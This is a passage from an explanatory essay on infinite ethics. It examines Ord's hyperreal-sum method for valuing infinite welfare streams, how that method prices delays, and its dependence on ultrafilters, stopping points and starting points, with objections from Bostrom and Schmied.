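The entries that Bostrom rejected as a measure of a sequence's value therefore measure the loss from delaying it. This loss is u_ω, the entry at position ω. If we put a zero in front of a list and still add up only four entries, the old fourth entry drops out of the total. In the same way, putting a zero in front of an infinite sequence drops u_ω from its hyperreal sum.

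| u | Value of u | Value of (0, u) | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, ...) | ω | ω − 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1, −1, ...) | −ω | −ω + 1 | −1 |
| (1, 2, 3, ...) | ω(ω + 1)/2 | ω(ω − 1)/2 | ω |
| (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) | 2^ω − 1 | 2^(ω − 1) − 1 | 2^(ω − 1) |
| (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) | 2 − 2/2^ω | 2 − 4/2^ω | 2/2^ω |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | ω/2, rounded up | ω/2, rounded down | 1 or 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 or −1 |

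Delaying (1, 2, 3, ...) has an infinite cost, ω, but this is only an infinitesimal fraction of the sequence's total value, ω(ω + 1)/2, whereas delaying (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) costs slightly more than half of the total. Ord accepts the infinite cost in the first case because the delay produces the same list as a loss of one unit in every period.

If welfare grows continuously, even a one-second delay has an infinite cost. Suppose welfare flows at rate t at time t, so that its total value is ω²/2. A delay of s years reduces this to (ω − s)²/2, a loss of sω − s²/2, which is infinite for any positive real number s.

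In the fifth row of the table, both sequences have an ordinary sum of 2, but the delay still lowers the value by an infinitesimal amount. Ord calls this "a kind of infinitesimal impatience" and allows us to remove it by rounding each finite value to the nearest ordinary number. The delay then makes no difference, as under catching-up.

In the last two rows, the cost depends on whether ω is odd or even. Like an ordinary whole number, a hyperreal whole number must be one or the other, and the ultrafilter determines which ω is. If the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, ω is odd and delaying (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) by one period costs 1. Otherwise, ω is even and the delay costs nothing. A two-period delay costs 1 in either case, because exactly one of the entries at positions ω and ω − 1 is a 1.

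The method also measures the effect of inserting infinitely many zeros. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation with a finite supply of energy could have infinitely many years of experience if it alternated fixed periods of activity with ever longer periods of hibernation. Ord calculates that the value of this future may be only about log ω, although people usually take it to be as valuable as one without hibernation. For example, if the active years are years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each is worth 1, the total is 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. This is infinite, but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω.

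### Agreement with overtaking

When a value depends on the ultrafilter, Ord says we could leave it undefined, or choose one ultrafilter and accept what it implies. Ord prefers a third option, calling a claim determinately true if it holds for every free ultrafilter, determinately false if it holds for none, and indeterminate otherwise. It is then determinately true that the loss from delaying (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is either 0 or 1, but indeterminate which.

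On this reading, one sequence is determinately better than another exactly when its running total is greater in every period from some point on. If the first sequence's running total is greater from period T onward, only finitely many periods can be exceptions, so the remaining periods form a large set under every free ultrafilter. If instead its running total is less than or equal to the second's in infinitely many periods, those periods form a large set under some free ultrafilter, and under that ultrafilter the first sequence is not better.

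This matches the "greater than" version of overtaking, which leaves (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and its delay unranked. The "at least" version ranks the original sequence higher because that sequence is at least as good under every ultrafilter and strictly better under some.

The sum of an infinite sequence can depend on the ultrafilter even when the effect of changing the sequence does not. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... equals ω/2 + 1/2 if the ultrafilter makes ω odd and −ω/2 if it makes ω even. Adding 7 to one entry raises the sum by exactly 7 in either case. A delay can change infinitely many entries, so its effect may also depend on the ultrafilter.

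#### What the numbers add

Ord acknowledges that overtaking is simpler if we only want to know which sequence is better. Hyperreal values also measure how much better it is, which matters when the outcome is uncertain. Bostrom points out that we cannot combine a mere ranking of outcomes with probabilities. Suppose a planner can choose between a certain one-year delay of (1, 1, 1, ...), worth ω − 1, and a gamble with probability p of a three-year delay and otherwise no delay. The gamble is worth ω − 3p, so it is better if p is below 1/3.

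We could reach the same answer by applying overtaking to expected running totals, without mentioning hyperreal numbers. Ord has some sympathy with the objection that the method is just "asymptotics in disguise", but replies that we could say the same about irrational numbers. We could replace every statement about π with one about polygons that approximate a circle, but that would make mathematics much more cumbersome.

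Infinite costs cause trouble for decisions under risk. A one-in-a-million chance of delaying (1, 2, 3, ...) by one period has an expected cost of ω/1,000,000, which is greater than any finite loss. A planner who maximises expected value should therefore sacrifice any finite amount of present welfare to avoid that chance. Ord recognises that the theory is "fanatical" in this sense, but notes that very large finite values raise similar problems. Ord's best guess is that the solution is to limit how much morality demands, so that people may sometimes choose the worse option.

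### Choosing an ultrafilter

We have to choose an ultrafilter to rank every pair of sequences, but nobody can specify one explicitly because its existence depends on the Axiom of Choice. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who notes that Ord's proposal creates this new problem while solving older ones. Ord notes that if the continuum hypothesis is true, the hyperreals built from different ultrafilters all have the same structure. But this does not settle the cost of a delay, because ω can still be odd under one ultrafilter and even under another.

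Bostrom compares a sequence of zeros with (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, ...), whose running totals repeat 1, −1, 0. The second sequence can be better than the first, worse than it or equally good, depending on the ultrafilter. Delaying the second sequence lowers its value by 1 if the ultrafilter contains the set of positions that leave a remainder of 1 or 0 when divided by three, and raises it by 2 if the ultrafilter contains the set that leaves a remainder of 2. Bostrom suggests that a defender could welcome this indeterminacy, because our intuitions about the two sequences are also unclear.

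Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, finds this reply fairly persuasive, but a reader's comment on the essay gives a harder case. Consider the sequences

a = (1, −1, 2, −2, ...) and b = (−1, 1, −2, 2, ...).

The running totals of a are 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, ..., and those of b are the same with the signs reversed. If ω is even, both sequences are worth 0. Putting a zero in front of each sequence moves its totals along one place, so the sequences are then worth ω/2 and −ω/2. If ω is odd, the original sequences differ by an infinite amount and the delayed ones are equal. The commenter objects that the better option is better only because its good periods come earlier, and that this is a strange basis for an infinite difference in a theory meant to avoid discounting.

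No choice of ultrafilter avoids this, because moving every position one place later turns odd positions into even ones, and only one of these sets can be large. We can avoid the problem by making only determinate claims, since a is at least as good as b under every ultrafilter, both before and after the delay. But then we no longer have a complete ranking.

Ord also suggests averaging over all ultrafilters. Intuitively, ω is odd for half of them and even for the other half, so the average value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is 1/4, which is also its Abel sum. Averaging the cost of delaying (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) in this way gives 1/2, the same cost as under the Compensation Principle. For Bostrom's repeating sequence, the possible costs of 1, −2 and 1 average 0, which is also the long-run average of its entries. But Ord has not found a satisfactory definition of the average. It would have to specify,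 for example, for what share of ultrafilters the set of good periods is large when good and neutral blocks keep doubling in length, so that the proportion of good periods never converges.

### Moving the end along with the start

In a footnote, Ord describes a variant in which delaying a stream doesn't lower its value. The usual method adds up welfare until time ω, no matter when the stream begins. The variant shifts the endpoint by as much as the start, so if a stream begins at time a, the variant adds up its welfare until time ω + a. If welfare of 1 per year begins a year late, the usual total is ω − 1, but the variant adds up welfare from time 1 to time ω + 1 and gets ω. Delaying (1, 2, 3, ...) also leaves its value unchanged.

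The variant can treat a delay differently from a loss. If Ann is born on time but has welfare 0, the stream still begins in period 1 and loses a unit of welfare. If Ann and everyone after her are born a period later, the stream begins in period 2 and loses no welfare. The sequence is (0, 1, 1, ...) in both cases, so we have to specify separately when the stream begins.

However, the value of the whole may no longer equal the sum of its parts. The stream (1, 1, 1, ...) is worth ω. If we divide it after the first period, the first part is worth 1 and the rest, which begins in period 2 and ends at ω + 1, is worth ω, so the parts add up to ω + 1.

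This can change what a planner should do. Suppose a government can either found a settlement now that produces 1 unit of welfare a year forever, or first spend a year on a task worth 0.01. If we value the task and the settlement separately, waiting is worth ω + 0.01, which is more than the ω from founding the settlement now. If we value them together as one stream that starts now, waiting is worth only ω − 0.99. A government that values them separately every year will always choose to wait, and will end up with 0.01 a year forever. The usual method avoids this problem, but it has to count a delay as lowering a stream's value.

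### Why stop at ω?

Ord has no principled reason for ending the sum at ω rather than at some other infinite number. Stopping at ω/2 would also include every ordinary period. There is no smallest infinite hyperreal, so no stopping point includes all the ordinary periods and nothing else. One of Ord's suggestions is to choose ω arbitrarily, just as we could have used any platinum rod to define the metre.

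The comparison with the metre works for some delays, where changing the stopping point can change the size of the cost but doesn't turn a loss into a gain. Stopping at 2ω instead of ω doubles the cost of delaying (1, 2, 3, ...) from ω to 2ω, and leaves the cost of delaying (1, 1, 1, ...) at 1. Stopping at ω/2 makes the cost of delaying (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) infinitely many times larger, but still infinitesimal.

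The comparison with units of length fails for (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). If ω is odd, the delay lowers the total by 1 when we stop at ω but leaves it unchanged when we stop at ω + 1. A new stopping point can therefore change whether one sequence is better than another, whereas a new unit of length never changes which of two rods is longer. Only determinate rankings don't depend on the stopping point, because a running total that stays ahead from some finite period onward is also ahead at every infinite position.

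### Where to start counting

The choice of starting point creates a similar problem. If two outcomes share a past, we can count from the moment of choice or from some earlier event. Starting m periods earlier adds m shared entries to the front of both sequences, so the cost of a delay becomes the entry at position ω − m. For (1, 2, 3, ...), the cost is then ω − m instead of ω. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), starting one period earlier changes a cost of 1 to 0, or a cost of 0 to 1.

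In worlds with no first moment, the starting point matters even more. Bostrom suggests adding up welfare outwards from the person who makes the decision. Dan and Daniela both have daily welfare levels (..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ...), but Daniela is always a day behind. If we count outwards from the day when Dan is at 0, Dan's totals are 0, 0, 0, ... and Daniela's are −1, −3, −5, ..., so the delay costs 2ω − 1. If we instead count each life outwards from the day when that person is at 0, both lives are worth 0 and the delay costs nothing.

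Ord considers this problem more serious for space than for time, because most people think that space in our universe has no privileged centre. He concludes that the theory must be developed much further before it can apply to a physically realistic universe. Schmied considers making the starting point depend on the observer but finds this unprincipled.

Schmied also asks how often such cases arise in practice. Starting an action one step later might shift an infinite sequence, but Schmied doubts that we could do this while keeping everything else the same. But we don't need to shift the whole world. If a government founds a settlement a year late, the rest of the world can continue on its usual dates. Hyperreal sums are additive, so the rest of the world cancels out when we compare the two outcomes, and the delay reduces total welfare by the same amount as if the settlement were the only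 source of welfare. In reality, the delay would also affect other things, and we would have to include those effects.

Schmied argues that the method's main drawbacks all follow from giving up cardinal numbers, which treat two infinite collections as equal if we can pair up their members. Those who want infinity plus one to exceed infinity should therefore expect order to matter. This explains why rearranging (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) can change its value, but it does not show that the original order matters morally. The reader who proposed the sequences a and b asks where a morally significant order could come from, if not from space and time.

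### Populations listed by person

Ord leaves aside people who are not in any order, because running totals require an order. Hyperreal sums do not strictly require one, however. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, studies such sums over any infinite set of indices.

One way to construct them is to use finite groups of people instead of the first n positions. We calculate the total welfare of every finite group, and an ultrafilter determines which collections of groups count as large. For any finite group, the collection of all finite groups that contain it must count as large, so that everyone's welfare eventually enters the comparison. One world is then determinately better than another with the same inhabitants if there is a finite group such that every finite group containing it has a higher total in the first world. Bostrom describes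 essentially the same test, which the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan had proposed without using hyperreals.

If Ann, Ben, Cleo and everyone after them live the same lives one period later, every finite group has the same total welfare as before. The delay therefore changes total welfare by exactly 0 under every ultrafilter, even if the welfare levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on. If everyone instead lives at the original time but loses one unit of welfare, a group of n people loses n units, and the total loss is infinite. This version of the method can therefore distinguish the delay from the loss.

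However, it leaves many more comparisons indeterminate. If infinitely many people gain a unit and infinitely many others lose one, we can always enlarge a finite group to include more gainers than losers, or more losers than gainers. The change is an infinite gain under some ultrafilters and an infinite loss under others, even if each generation has 99 gainers for every loser. If the delay changes who is born, the two worlds contain different people, so we cannot compare the totals of the same groups.
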